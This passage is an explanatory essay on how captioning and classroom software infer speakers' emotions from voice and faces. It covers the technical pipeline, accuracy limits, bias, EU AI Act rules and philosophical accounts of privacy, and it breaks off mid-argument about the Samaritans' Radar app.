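# Consent, privacy and covert sensing when AI infers a speaker's emotions in captions and classrooms

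## How captions and classroom tools read emotion from a voice

Affective captions show a speaker's tone or emotion as well as the words, through colour, letter weight, emoji, vibration or a bracketed tag such as "sad". They serve mainly deaf and hard-of-hearing readers, who can follow what someone said from ordinary captions but often miss how the person said it. Some classroom software similarly estimates pupils' mood or attention and passes the estimate to a teacher. Both kinds of tool depend on emotion inference, the automatic estimation of what a person feels. Captioning tools infer emotion mainly from the voice, and classroom tools may also use a camera. The person who benefits is often not the person analysed. A deaf student learns something about the lecturer's mood, and a teacher about the pupils', even if the lecturer and pupils did not ask for the analysis.

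De Lacerda Pataca, Lee and colleagues (2023) note in *Visualization of Speech Prosody and Emotion in Captions* that people have wanted more expressive captions for at least 40 years. A human stenographer can add a hint in parentheses, but automatic captions give only the words. Much of what they leave out is prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, rhythm and pace of speech. Prosody helps a listener work out which of several meanings a sentence has. It also carries mood, only some of which the speaker means to convey. People can often pick up the mood of someone speaking a language they do not know.

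### From the microphone to the screen

Suppose a friend who has just missed a train says "that's just great" in a low, flat voice. Software goes through roughly five steps to turn that remark into an affective caption.

First, a microphone turns the sound into a series of numbers, often 16,000 for each second of speech. Captions for a video on a phone don't need a microphone, because the software can use the sound the phone is already playing.

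Speech recognition then turns the numbers into text, with a time attached to each stretch. *What the Waveform Knows* (Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar, 2026) describes this and the following steps for Caption Studio, a platform that processes recorded audio and video. Caption Studio also works out who spoke when, which is called diarization. In its simpler mode, it treats a pause as a possible change of speaker. In its other mode, it computes an embedding for each stretch of speech, a list of numbers that characterises the voice, and groups stretches with similar embeddings.

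In the third step, the software extracts prosody. To measure loudness, it takes a short slice of the signal with N values and computes the root mean square, √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_N²) / N), which grows as the sound wave gets taller. Pitch corresponds to how many times per second the vocal folds open and close. One common way to measure it is to slide a copy of the signal along the original until the two match again. If they match after 5 milliseconds, the pitch is 1/0.005, or 200 hertz. The software calculates pace from the transcript, in words per minute, and finds pauses from the silences. The remark about the train would be quiet, with a pitch that hardly changes.

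Next, a model converts these measurements into a statement about emotion. Some systems skip the hand-picked measurements, or the transcript, and work from the sound itself. *Modulate raises $25M to sell AI that listens to voice calls* (Dina, 2026) describes a Boston company whose platform analyses voice signals directly. Both kinds of system usually output either a simple label from a fixed list, such as "angry" or "happy", or a pair of scores for valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to excited.

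The two scores come from the psychologist James Russell's model of emotion, which treats feelings as points on a plane. *Audio emotion recognition for atypical hearing* (2026) places 36 feelings on it. On scales from −1 to 1, a model might put an angry sentence at valence −0.6 and arousal 0.8, and a sad one at the same valence but arousal −0.5. Labels are common where actors recorded the speech, while researchers who study everyday speech often prefer scores because they allow finer distinctions, according to *Looking for Affect in Spontaneous Finnish Speech through Linguistic Interpretability* (2026). The scores for that study's Finnish recordings came from listeners' ratings. A model trained on such ratings learns to predict how a voice sounds to a listener, which may differ from what the speaker feels.

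Many products advertise "sentiment analysis", which can mean analysis of the transcript alone. Caption Studio, for example, looks up the transcript's words in a list of positive and negative terms and labels each segment positive, neutral or negative. A word list would probably rate "that's just great" as positive, while a model of the voice might rate it low in valence and arousal. Some systems use both the words and the voice. De Lacerda Pataca and colleagues describe an early design that merged emotions extracted from the audio with an analysis of the content and showed the result as one of four emojis.

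In the last step, the tool displays the result. A caption reader sees it attached to a line of text, and a teacher may see it as a notice or a chart. The display doesn't have to name a feeling. De Lacerda Pataca and colleagues built three caption styles, one showing prosody, one showing emotions and one showing both.

### What data the chain creates, and where they go

These steps produce a recording, a transcript, a voice embedding, pitch and loudness curves, and an emotion label, all of which software can keep or pass on. All of this data is about the speaker, even when it is stored on the reader's phone. The captioning app Captio AI is an example, although its selling point is naming speakers rather than detecting their emotions. To label a friend's lines with the friend's name, the app needs about 20 seconds of that friend's recorded speech (Dovžan Kukić, 2026, *Captio AI*). It analyses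 and stores the saved voice only on the phone, which belongs to the reader rather than the friend.

Captioning products differ in where they process speech and what they store. Google says on its help page *Live Caption* that its Android captioning processes all audio and captions on the device and never stores them or sends them to Google. Rylo, a US captioning service, needs an internet connection for phone calls but can transcribe face-to-face conversations offline, and it automatically saves in-person transcripts to the user's device. About a year after the captioning app XRAI Glass started in 2022, Stanford Social Innovation Review reported that it connected to cloud transcription services from Amazon, Microsoft and Deepgram. The company behind the smart glasses Mira says it never stores audio, but the glasses produce a written transcript of what everyone says, and Gizmodo doubted that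 the difference matters much.

Recorded meetings can involve the most outside companies. Caption Studio can fetch a meeting from Zoom's cloud, export the results as subtitles, a spreadsheet or a data file, and post summaries to Slack or Microsoft Teams. Users can also ask an Anthropic model about the transcript in a chat panel. Data from one meeting could pass through the systems of three outside companies, in addition to those of whoever runs the platform.

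### How classroom tools differ

In a classroom system, the estimate goes to the person in charge. *Design of interactive feedback system for university online education classroom* (Jie and Li, 2026) describes a system that uses a convolutional neural network to recognise students' emotions from images, audio and text. Recognising an emotion takes 149.2 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough to follow a class as it happens. The system then notifies the instructor and offers the student personalised recommendations. From their own experiments, Jie and Li report 93.3% accuracy and about three times as much interaction between students within a 30-minute interval.

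The camera matters more in classroom tools than in captioning. Most students say little during a class, so a tool that relied on voice alone would have no data on them for most of the hour. With images, it can estimate the emotions of a student who has not spoken at all. The reader of an affective caption can judge whether the tag "sad" fits the words beside it, but an instructor who gets a notice about a silent student has no words to check it against. The instructor also usually has some power over the student, at least through marks.

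### What is on sale in 2026

The most widely available affective captions come from Google. Its feature for Android phones, Expressive Captions, writes words in capitals when the speaker is intense, stretches words the speaker draws out ("Amaaazing!") and labels sounds such as laughter. In December 2025 it also began to name feelings, with the tags "joyful" and "sad", which Ghosh (2025), a product director at Google, announced in *New Android features keep you focused on what matters most*. Android Authority reported that YouTube has similar tags, "joy" and "sadness", which appear before the text. On Android, Expressive Captions is on by default for anyone who uses Live Caption in a supported version of English.

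According to Android's *Say hello to Expressive Captions*, the feature works on videos, live streams, and video messages from friends and family played on the phone, but not on calls, which limits whose voices it analyses. The same page lists it as available only in English in the United States, though Google's help page also lists Australian, British and Canadian English on newer versions of Android.

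Rylo comes closer to live conversation. The company, called Nagish until 2026, is certified by the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, and offers free captioned calls to Americans with hearing loss. When it changed its name, it announced that its phone app would add "sentiment analysis, tone detection" and other context in real time. On its website, Rylo already promises that users can understand "speaker sentiment". The feature is probably still new, since Hearing Health & Technology Matters' *From Captions to Context* (2026), a late-August interview with Rylo's chief executive, lists sentiment analysis among emerging tools. It analyses whoever is on the other end of the line, who need not have installed anything or even heard of Rylo.

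Captioning glasses are also now an ordinary consumer product. HearingTracker's *Hear with Your Eyes* lists half a dozen options, including Meta's Ray-Ban Display and a newer XRAI model. AirCaps, which cost $649 in early 2026, project green text that seems to float in front of the wearer and can translate conversations into over 60 languages, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Reading the room*. The magazine describes transcription and translation of words. Adding tone to the captions would take further engineering, though not much once the audio reaches a phone.

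Affective captions for lectures are at the prototype stage. *Adaptive Captioning with Emotional Cues* (Ubur, Rho and Gracanin, 2025) tested four caption designs for science and engineering teaching with 24 participants, eight of whom were deaf or hard of hearing. One design put key words in bold or colour and made the text rise slightly to imitate changes in the voice, and another added emojis and small icons. The captions imitated real-time use, but the software worked on recorded four-minute clips, so the study does not show that the captions would work in a live lecture.

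Caption Studio falls somewhere in between. It already produces sentiment scores from words and curves of pitch and loudness, but it does not yet label emotions. Chin and colleagues list emotion labels as proposed, along with indicators of stress, fatigue and vocal health that would use some of the same measurements. They caution that such features are evidence from recorded speech and do not directly measure a speaker's internal state.

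### The parties and the four cases

Five roles recur in disputes about these tools. Three are the speaker, whose voice the software analyses, the caption reader, and the bystander, who is anyone else whose voice or face the tool picks up by accident. The other two come from EU law, where the provider is whoever supplies an AI system and the deployer is whoever uses it in a professional capacity. One person can hold two roles at once, and sometimes nobody holds a particular role.

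Most uses fall into four cases. The first is a private conversation, in which a deaf adult reads affective captions on a phone or glasses while talking to a friend. Nobody else has arranged the conversation, and it may be unplanned. One hard-of-hearing student at Yale was trying out AirCaps on campus when he ran into two friends, and he read their side of the chat as they talked. Those captions showed only words, not emotions. In 2026, a call through Rylo Phone comes closest to a private conversation with affective captions.

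In the lecture, a university provides affective captions to a deaf student. The lecturer is at work, speaking to a whole room for perhaps an hour at a time, and the tool marks the lecturer's tone throughout for one or a few listeners.

The recorded meeting is a captioned video call in which the captions carry emotion tags, and the organisation stores these tags with the transcript. Months later, someone who was not there can look up who sounded annoyed and at which point on the agenda. Caption Studio already has most of the features needed for this, but not the emotion tags.

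A classroom dashboard lets a school show teachers the estimated mood of pupils, without captions. Jie and Li built a similar system for adult students online. In a school, most of the people analysed are children, who cannot simply choose not to attend.

| Case | Speaker | Who sees the emotion | Deployer | A likely bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private conversation | The friend | The deaf adult | None, as the use is personal | Someone at the next table |
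| Lecture | The lecturer | The deaf student | The university | A student who asks a question |
| Recorded meeting | Everyone who talks | Participants and later readers of the transcript | The organisation that holds the meeting | A family member in a participant's home |
| Classroom dashboard | The pupils | The teachers | The school | A visitor to the classroom |

Small changes in the set-up can move people from one column to another. If the deaf student watches a recording of the lecture on an Android phone with Expressive Captions switched on, the tags may well appear without the university deciding to use them, and the student is then using the tool privately. If the university posts the lecture on YouTube, the tags may reach anyone who turns on the captions.

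## What counts as inferring an emotion, and how often the inference is right

A caption reader could learn three things about a friend's voice. The first is a measurement, for example that one sentence was louder and higher in pitch than the last. The second is a description of the expression, such as "raised voice", which anyone within earshot could confirm. The third is a claim about feeling, such as "angry", which nobody can confirm from the sound alone and which software can easily get wrong even when its measurements are right.

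When a friend shouts "over here!" across a noisy restaurant, a caption can accurately tag the loud, high voice as "raised voice". The tag "angry" would be false, because people speak up in noise to be heard. A deaf person who can see the restaurant will probably ignore the "angry" tag. On a captioned phone call, the same person can't see why the other speaker is shouting and has less reason to doubt it.

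Sarcasm is harder to classify. When the friend who missed the train says "that's just great", "flat voice" is a fair description. To call the remark sarcastic, a listener has to combine the flat voice with the cheerful words and the missed train. Even then, "sarcastic" mostly describes what the speaker means. The friend could be furious or already amused.

Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, separates the emotion a speaker feels, the emotion a listener perceives and the emotion the speaker tries to convey. For example, a lecturer who has taught the same course for nine years may have learned to deliver it at a quick pace and with wide changes in pitch, even when tired. The tag "animated" would describe this delivery accurately. The tag "excited" would match what the lecturer wants to convey and what the students hear, but it might not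 match what the lecturer feels. Mohammad adds that researchers often present their work as recognizing felt emotion, and that people probably misuse and misinterpret this framing more than any other.

Google's Expressive Captions mix these kinds of output. Capital letters for an intense voice describe the expression, while the tags "joyful" and "sad" look like claims about the speaker. Writing "sounds sad" would be more honest and add one word.

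### Where EU law draws the line

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, uses a similar distinction. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions of natural persons" from their biometric data. The Act defines biometric data as personal data obtained by technically processing features of someone's body or behaviour, including their voice. A system can count as emotion recognition without identifying who the person is. Emotion recognition systems are subject to extra duties, and in schools and workplaces the Act bans most systems that infer emotions from biometric data.

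Recital 18, in the explanatory text at the front of the Act, lists examples of emotions, including happiness, anger, embarrassment and contempt. It excludes "readily apparent" expressions such as a smile, a raised voice or a whisper, unless a system uses them to infer an emotion. Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, a broadcaster can count how often its news presenters smile at the camera without doing emotion recognition, but software that concludes a presenter is happy is doing emotion recognition.

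By the same reasoning, the definition covers an "angry" tag for the friend in the restaurant but not a "shouting" tag. An "angry tone" tag probably counts too, because the Commission warns against avoiding the rules by calling the result an attitude.

It is less clear whether the Act covers captions that show only prosody. Bold or stretched letters don't name an emotion, which suggests that it doesn't. But readers want them partly because they reveal mood, so a regulator could argue that the software is using a raised voice to infer emotion. The Act is probably better read as covering only inferences made by the AI system. A reader who sees bold letters and decides that a friend is cross is making the inference themselves, as a hearing listener does.

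Recital 18 also leaves out physical states such as pain and fatigue. Tagging a lecturer's flat voice as "bored" would therefore fall within the definition, but tagging it as "tired" would not, although the software may have no way to tell which is true.

Inferring emotion from text alone does not count, because words are not biometric data. The Commission's example is software that works out the tone of an article from its wording. Inferring emotion from the rhythm of someone's typing does count, because typing rhythm is a behavioural characteristic. Software that detects anger in an email could therefore count or not, depending on whether it analyses the words or the keystrokes. Caption Studio's word list for sentiment seems to belong with text, though the Commission's example concerns writing and not a transcript of speech. Even though text analysis does not count, a transcript in which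 someone says "I'm miserable" reveals more about their emotions than most pitch curves do.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) contain several examples close to the four cases. Call-centre software that analyses customers' tone, pitch and volume to judge their satisfaction counts as emotion recognition. A smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood from signals such as voice and heart rate also counts, even if nobody else sees the result. Software that monitors a driver for signs of drowsiness does not. The call-centre example resembles a phone call with affective captions, and the smartwatch example suggests that an emotion tag still counts when only one deaf reader sees it.

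Another example in the draft is a concert venue that screens voices, faces and movements to find parts of the crowd that are turning aggressive. The Commission counts this as emotion recognition because the system examines individuals in order to assess the crowd. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, reads the definition as excluding groups. If the Commission's view prevails, software that shows teachers only the average mood of a class would still count as emotion recognition if it calculates that average from individual pupils.

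The Future of Privacy Forum also finds it unclear whether mood counts as emotion, since the Act does not distinguish them. More recent guidance suggests that mood does count. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the Commission's final July 2026 guidelines on transparency give a wearable that infers mood as an example of a covered system, in addition to the smartwatch in the draft. Guidelines do not bind the courts, but a provider would be unwise to rely on a distinction between mood and emotion.

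Intention is harder to define. Article 3(39) mentions it, but none of the examples in Recital 18 is clearly an intention, and the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Commission never defines the word. One of the Commission's examples, a system that infers that a student is furious and about to become violent, combines a feeling with a prediction. The ban for schools and workplaces mentions only emotions. The law firm Freshfields understands the Commission to extend it to intentions, while the Future of Privacy Forum has doubts.

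The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether the ban covers a system that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions. Most affective captioning tools fit that description. Regulators will probably say it does, because otherwise any provider could avoid the ban by selling emotion detection together with a transcript.

### What researchers use as the right answer

To calculate how often a model is right, researchers need a correct answer for each recording, called the ground truth. No instrument measures a feeling directly, so they use a substitute.

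Acted speech is the cheapest source of labelled recordings. A researcher asks an actor to sound angry and labels the recording "anger". A model that scores well on these recordings has learned how performers convey anger on request. *VocalAffectBench* (2026), a test for AI models that take audio as input, uses acted clips, and a single reviewer checked that each one matched its intended emotion. Its developers acknowledge that acted speech limits what the results can show about spontaneous conversation.

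For natural speech, researchers usually rely on listeners' ratings. A table in *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) lists 151,654 clips from 1,409 speakers in the 2019 version of MSP-Podcast, a collection of podcast speech labeled by online crowdworkers. These raters are normally strangers to the speaker, and "accuracy" means agreement with their impression.

Researchers can also ask the speaker. Self-report is the only one of these methods meant to measure felt emotion, but speakers may misremember, feel embarrassed or lack the right word. Mohammad points out that people can't fully determine even their own emotional state. Being asked can also change the speaker's mood.

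The right substitute depends on who will use the result. A deaf person who wants to know how a friend sounded to everyone else at the table can reasonably accept listeners' ratings. A teacher with a classroom dashboard wants to know whether a pupil really is upset or bored, and a stranger's impression of the pupil's voice is a poor guide to that. Recorded meetings usually have no ground-truth emotion label, as Chin and colleagues point out for ordinary business calls.

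### How accurate the models are

Scores above 90% are common for acted speech, but many come from tests on speakers who were also in the training data. A model trained on an actor's angry voice can later use the actor's identity as a shortcut to the emotion. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured this effect by testing seven model designs from five published papers in two ways, keeping each design's architecture and training recipe the same. One test used recordings of the same speakers for training and testing, and the other tested the models only on new speakers.

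| Model | Recordings | Accuracy with familiar speakers | Accuracy with new speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2 model | EMO-DB, 10 speakers | 96.8% | 89.9% |
| wav2vec2 model | RAVDESS, 24 speakers | 84.7% | 70.8% |
| EmoFormer | RAVDESS, 24 speakers | 91.5% | 55.2% |
| EmoFormer | EARS, 107 speakers | 80.4% | 49.6% |
| Small convolutional network | SAVEE, 4 speakers | 88.1% | 25.0% |

Random guessing would score 12% to 15% on these recordings. Across 21 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy fell by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points when the speakers were new. Some of the original papers made the shortcut easier by creating altered copies of recordings before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the test set could include a pitch-shifted version of a training clip.

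The largest fall reflects the data as much as the model, because SAVEE has only four speakers and so provides very little variety for training. The 31-point fall on EARS is harder to explain this way, because EARS has 107 speakers. The wav2vec2 model held up best, probably because it was pretrained on a large amount of unlabelled speech. A recent product built on a similar model may work better on unfamiliar speakers than the older designs did.

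Captioning software has usually not been trained on the voice of the lecturer or friend it is captioning, so it needs to be accurate with new speakers. This matters for classrooms too, so the 93.3% that Jie and Li report for their classroom system is hard to interpret without knowing whether the students in the test also appeared in the training data.

All of these figures come from recordings made for research. Natural speech is harder to classify because, according to *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026), there is background noise, speakers differ more, and most of what people say is neutral or only weakly emotional. That imbalance makes overall accuracy misleading. If 90 of 100 sentences are neutral and 5 are angry, a model that always answers "neutral" is right 90% of the time but finds none of the anger. Researchers therefore also report recall, the share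 of angry sentences that the model labels as angry, which is zero in this example.

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations*, Yeung, He and colleagues (2026) tested open-source models on real conversations between clinicians, patients and patients' families. Every model had near-zero recall for surprise and for sadness, fear and anger, the emotions a caption reader would least want to miss. Yet the models agreed with each other 90.8% of the time, so agreement between models is no evidence that they are right. This was a pilot study in a single setting, and the reference labels came from the researchers' own consensus.

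Attempts to close the gap between acted and natural speech have not achieved much so far. *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) describes methods that adjust a trained model to new recordings while it is in use. When a model trained on acted emotion was used on "natural" emotion, most of these methods helped very little. The natural speech in this test was improvised, so it was probably still easier to classify than everyday conversation.

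*EmoNet-Voice* (2025) compared seven audio models' ratings of synthetic voice clips with experts' ratings. The best model reached a rank correlation of 0.418, where 1 means that the model and experts put the clips in the same order and 0 means no relationship. Performance dropped sharply for calm, inconspicuous states such as concentration, which is a problem for classroom tools because they often try to estimate attention.

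### Faces, voices and what people report

Psychologists had raised similar doubts before these models existed. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, reviewed the research on inferring emotion from faces. It found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But angry people often don't scowl, and people often scowl for other reasons, such as concentration.

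Barrett and colleagues identified three problems. Reliability was limited because people express the same emotion in different ways. Specificity was lacking because the same expression can go with different emotions or with none. Generalisability was limited because researchers had not studied enough cultures and situations. Legislators used nearly the same three terms in Recital 44 of the AI Act, and the European Commission cites the review in its guidelines. Barrett and colleagues studied faces, so their results don't automatically apply to voices. But the shout in the restaurant clearly shows a lack of specificity, and the lecturer's example shows that people can sound as if they feel an emotion they don't.

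In *"I Didn't Know I Looked Angry"*, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2022) compared software's estimates of emotion with people's own reports. For one day, software estimated the emotions of 15 technology company employees from their faces as they worked, and the employees recorded how they felt in a diary. The estimates did not fully match the diaries, and adding information about the person's work raised the match only to 58.6%.

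Models have improved a great deal since 2022, but the recent evaluations described above do not repeat this comparison for voices. They score models against an actor's instructions or other people's judgements.

### Whose voices the models misread

An average score can hide large differences between speakers. All the clips in *VocalAffectBench* are in English with a General American accent, so a model could come first on that test and still misread a speaker from Glasgow or Lagos. Coverage of other languages is growing. The *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus*, for example, contains 41.6 hours of speech from 200 Thai actors, though this speech is also acted.

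Yeung and colleagues tested speech in the spine clinic that was both Mandarin and spontaneous, so it's unclear how much of the near-zero recall came from the language rather than from the speech being spontaneous. A fair comparison would use the same kind of natural conversation in several languages, with raters who grew up speaking each one.

Emotion inference is likely to be wrong more often for some groups of speakers than for others. Chin and colleagues note that normal pitch range, speaking rate and pauses vary with language, dialect and the speaker's body. They also cite a 2020 study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, which found that five commercial speech recognisers got about 35% of words wrong for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. Those systems are now old, and the study measured errors in words, not emotions. But an emotion model that learns mainly from one group's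 voices can also make more mistakes with other groups, and a wrong emotion label on a screen is harder to spot than a wrong word.

There is hardly any direct evidence of how often these inferences are right for deaf and autistic speakers. Neither group is a separate category in the evaluations described above. Some deaf people who speak can't hear their own pitch or loudness well enough to adjust it, and may sound loud or monotonous to others. Some autistic people speak with a flat pitch, and others with an unusually varied one. A model trained on the voices of actors who are neither deaf nor autistic could mistake these voices for angry, bored or excited ones.

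A model that mistakes someone's normal voice for sadness will keep making that mistake, so the errors don't average out over time. Comparing each speaker with their own usual voice would help, but the software would then have to store information about each voice. The problem can easily arise among the people affective captions are meant to help, since a deaf caption reader may have deaf friends whose voices the model may misread. Mohammad adds that users of a system that recognises only some ways of expressing emotion learn from it what counts as normal. A deaf reader with no other access to tone may have little basis for disagreeing with the system.

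### A design that stops at measurement

Caption Studio is a more cautious tool. It marks each output as measured, derived or unavailable, so a user can see, for example, whether the software told speakers apart by their voices or guessed from the pauses. For an eight-second demonstration clip, it reports a pace of 97.5 words a minute, speech in 81.3% of the recording and neutral wording, but no emotion.

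The tool stops there because, as Chin and colleagues write, a flat, quiet stretch of speech could come from a subdued mood, a bad microphone, tiredness, a different first language or dialect, or the way that person normally talks, and the sound alone doesn't show which. A manager who read the same stretch of a recorded meeting as "disengaged" would have chosen one of these explanations without knowing it.

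Chin and colleagues also refuse to produce scores for deception, credibility or trustworthiness, and they argue that no system should generate a deception score from speech alone. People and automated systems detect lies only slightly better than chance, and no vocal feature has proved a reliable sign of dishonesty. A deception score would be especially damaging in a stored transcript, where a hesitation before an answer could later count against the speaker.

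The label "derived" shows where a sentiment score came from, but not whether the score is right, and Caption Studio's word list still misses sarcasm. If the developers add the emotion labels they have proposed, they plan to attach a confidence estimate and an explanation of which parts of the sound led to the label. That would help people find faults in the model, but the label could still be wrong. In the restaurant, the explanation for "angry" would point to the loud, high part of the shout, which is what caused the error. Chin and colleagues have not yet measured the accuracy of the transcription and speaker separation on a large, varied set of real recordings.

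### Whether better accuracy would answer the objection

Critics often object that emotion recognition doesn't work and that it is intrusive. The US campaign group EPIC, for example, told the Dutch data protection authority that the science doesn't support these systems and that employers and schools can use them for mass surveillance. More accurate models would weaken the first objection but could strengthen the second, because a school that knew which pupils were unhappy would hold more sensitive information than one that had only unreliable guesses.

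Mohammad asks separately whether a system can determine someone's inner state at all and whether it is ethical to do so. He also lists harms that occur when a system works as designed. The legal case for restricting the technology also involves both questions. Recital 44 of the AI Act mentions unreliable science, intrusiveness, and the imbalance of power at work and in education, an imbalance that a better model would not change.

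Accuracy also changes how people treat the remaining mistakes. Someone who sees several wrong tags in an hour soon learns to ignore the tags. If the tags are right 97% of the time, the reader will probably stop checking them, and a friend wrongly tagged as contemptuous may struggle to persuade the reader otherwise.

Whether greater accuracy weakens the ethical objection depends on what the model is accurate about. A model that gets better at predicting how a voice sounds to listeners gives a deaf reader something closer to what hearing people at the table already have. That weakens the objection, because fewer speakers get a false label and the reader learns little that the others don't know. A model that gets better at detecting what the speaker actually feels could reveal grief that a friend has hidden from everyone at the table, which would give the friend more reason to object than a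 wrong label would.

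## Whether a feeling audible in the voice can still be private

Many people would mind a caption that tags them as "sad" more than a transcript of their words, even if the feeling was audible. The friend who missed the train said "that's just great" out loud, in a flat voice that anyone on the platform could hear. Nobody had to eavesdrop, and the friend had already let the feeling show, so it is hard to say what the friend loses when a caption adds the tag.

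The friend may be wrong to mind, because speaking aloud made the tone public along with everything in it. Or the friend may have shared only a sound, which the software then turned into a statement about a feeling. The answer depends on what privacy protects, which philosophers have disputed for decades. The classroom dashboard makes the question harder, since a pupil may not have chosen to say anything.

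### Loud quarrels and amplifiers

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1975 article *The Right to Privacy*. A couple are shouting at each other and have forgotten to close the windows. Thomson thought that someone who stops in the street to listen behaves badly but violates no right of theirs. If the couple instead quarrel quietly behind closed windows, and someone across the street trains an amplifier on the house to hear them, that person does violate their right to privacy. The listener may learn the same things in both cases, so whether the right is violated depends on how the listener learns them.

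A captioning phone on a café table is mostly like someone overhearing a conversation through an open window, because its microphone picks up roughly what a hearing person in the same seat would. But if the model uses features of the voice that no listener would notice, such as a tiny drop in pitch over several weeks of conversations, the software is a kind of amplifier, even with the speaker a metre away. A classroom dashboard is closer to an amplifier. Any one pupil's face is open to view, but a camera can watch thirty faces for an hour, which no teacher can do.

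Thomson's verdict on the open window can also be disputed. In *Thomson on privacy*, his 2012 course notes at Pomona College, Michael Green describes an argument over whether someone who lingers to hear a couple's whole quarrel violates their right. Green had maintained that the listener does, because it would make sense for the couple to feel violated. A colleague replied that people may use force to protect their rights, but the couple may not force anyone off a public pavement and can only close the windows. Green leaned towards the colleague's view, though he found it hard to say why. By the colleague's test, a friend who dislikes affective captions has no right against them but can stop talking, while a pupil has no comparable way to avoid being sensed.

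Thomson also held that privacy is not a separate right, because other rights, mainly over property and one's own body, already protect whatever people call private (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This makes it hard for her to explain why a quiet talk on a park bench would be private, since neither person owns the bench or the air. Thomas Scanlon replied in the same year with a theory of conventional zones of privacy, which Pomona College also covers. In these zones people can relax because they know that others will not watch or listen. Friends in a café have a rough shared idea of who might overhear them, but they don't yet have one about software that analyses their tone.

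### Access and control

An older view treats privacy as limited access to a person. In 1890, when new cameras made it possible to photograph people without their noticing, the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for legal protection of "the right to be let alone". They wrote that each person should normally decide how far their thoughts, sentiments and emotions reach others. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) groups this view with privacy as secrecy, solitude and confidentiality. It finds that limited access describes many invasions of privacy well but leaves out many others, and that the right to be let alone is a great slogan but too vague as a definition.

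If privacy means limited access to a person, a friend talking privately with a deaf adult who uses affective captions has little to complain about, because the friend has given the adult access. Pupils have not exactly given their teacher access, but nobody thinks a teacher invades their privacy by looking at them. There is a privacy problem in either case only if access to a voice or face is different from access to the feeling behind it. That distinction is plausible, but the idea of limited access does not explain where one kind of access ends and the other begins.

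Many philosophers prefer to define privacy as control over information about oneself. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, adopt Andrei Marmor's version, which bases the right to privacy on people's interest in reasonable control over how they present themselves, including the ability to show different sides to different people. Marmor says "reasonable" because people can't fully control how others see them and shouldn't have too much control over it.

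People manage their voices all day to control who hears what they feel. They sound cheerful for a customer and tired for a partner, though some of what they feel still comes through. When captions tag a friend's emotion in a private conversation, the friend loses little control, because the tag goes only to the person they were already addressing. A pupil who has had a bad night may want to look fine in front of the teacher and tell a friend the truth at lunch, but a classroom dashboard that works takes that choice away.

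Control and access theorists also differ over a dashboard that nobody looks at. According to Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, control theorists hold that a person's privacy right is violated once they lose the right kind of control, whereas access theorists often add that someone must gain access. Suppose the software estimates every pupil's mood for a term, but the teacher never opens the dashboard. A control theorist can already object, but an access theorist may not be able to until someone views the estimates.

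### Following the information

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that norms govern the appropriate flow of personal information even in public, and that these norms vary with the setting. As Rumbold and Wilson summarise the theory, the norms depend on the type of information, its subject, sender and recipient, and the terms on which it is shared. A patient can tell a doctor about a drinking problem without losing privacy. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the fact is the same but the recipient and the terms have changed.

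| | Private conversation | Classroom dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The friend | The pupil |
| Sender | The friend, whose voice the software labels | The software, since the pupil may say nothing |
| Recipient | The deaf adult | The teacher |
| Type of information | The feeling behind a remark | Mood or attention throughout a lesson |
| Terms | Between friends, who can correct a mistake on the spot | Pupils have to attend and may never see the estimate |

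In the private conversation, the captions mainly change the type of information the deaf adult receives, because a named feeling is more explicit than a tone of voice. The recipient stays the same, since the friend was already speaking to the deaf adult. If the deaf adult sent someone else a screenshot of a line tagged "angry", the recipient would change too, and the friend would have a much stronger complaint about the same tag.

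Teachers have always looked out for unhappy pupils, and most parents want them to. A defender of the dashboard can fairly say that teachers already received this broad type of information. But pupils no longer send it themselves. They used to reveal a mood by what they did or said, and a teacher who noticed could ask about it, and the pupil could answer "I'm fine". The dashboard gives the teacher an estimate without that exchange.

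The theory gives more precise answers than limited access does, but it needs settled norms, and there are hardly any for captions that name feelings. Expectations can also follow the technology, so if every school bought a dashboard, pupils would come to expect one. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, make a similar point about data protection law, that common practices are not necessarily justifiable. Majority norms can also overlook what some people consider private. Rumbold and Wilson give the example of an Orthodox Jewish woman who may regard a photograph of herself with her hair down as highly private, while a neighbour in an English village sees nothing private in it. Families and cultures also differ about showing anger or grief, so a school that allowed whatever most pupils didn't mind could wrong the rest.

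### Whether working something out can invade privacy

None of these accounts settles what happens when someone infers a private fact from a public one. In 2014 the Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in the UK and Ireland, launched a web app called Radar. It monitored the public tweets of everyone a subscriber followed on Twitter and alerted the subscriber if somebody seemed to be going through a tough time. It did not tell the people it monitored or ask for their consent. The charity explained that all the data was public, "so user privacy is not an issue". Within a couple of days, a petition accused Radar of sharing sensitive information about people's emotional and mental health. The Samaritans suspended Radar nine days after the launch and never brought it back.

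Radar analysed written words, but it had a lot in common with affective captions. Its purpose was kind, its material was open to anyone, and its output went to somebody other than the person analysed. Rumbold and Wilson use it to argue that an inference from public information can violate privacy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If someone has a right to keep a fact private, other people must respect that right until the person waives it.
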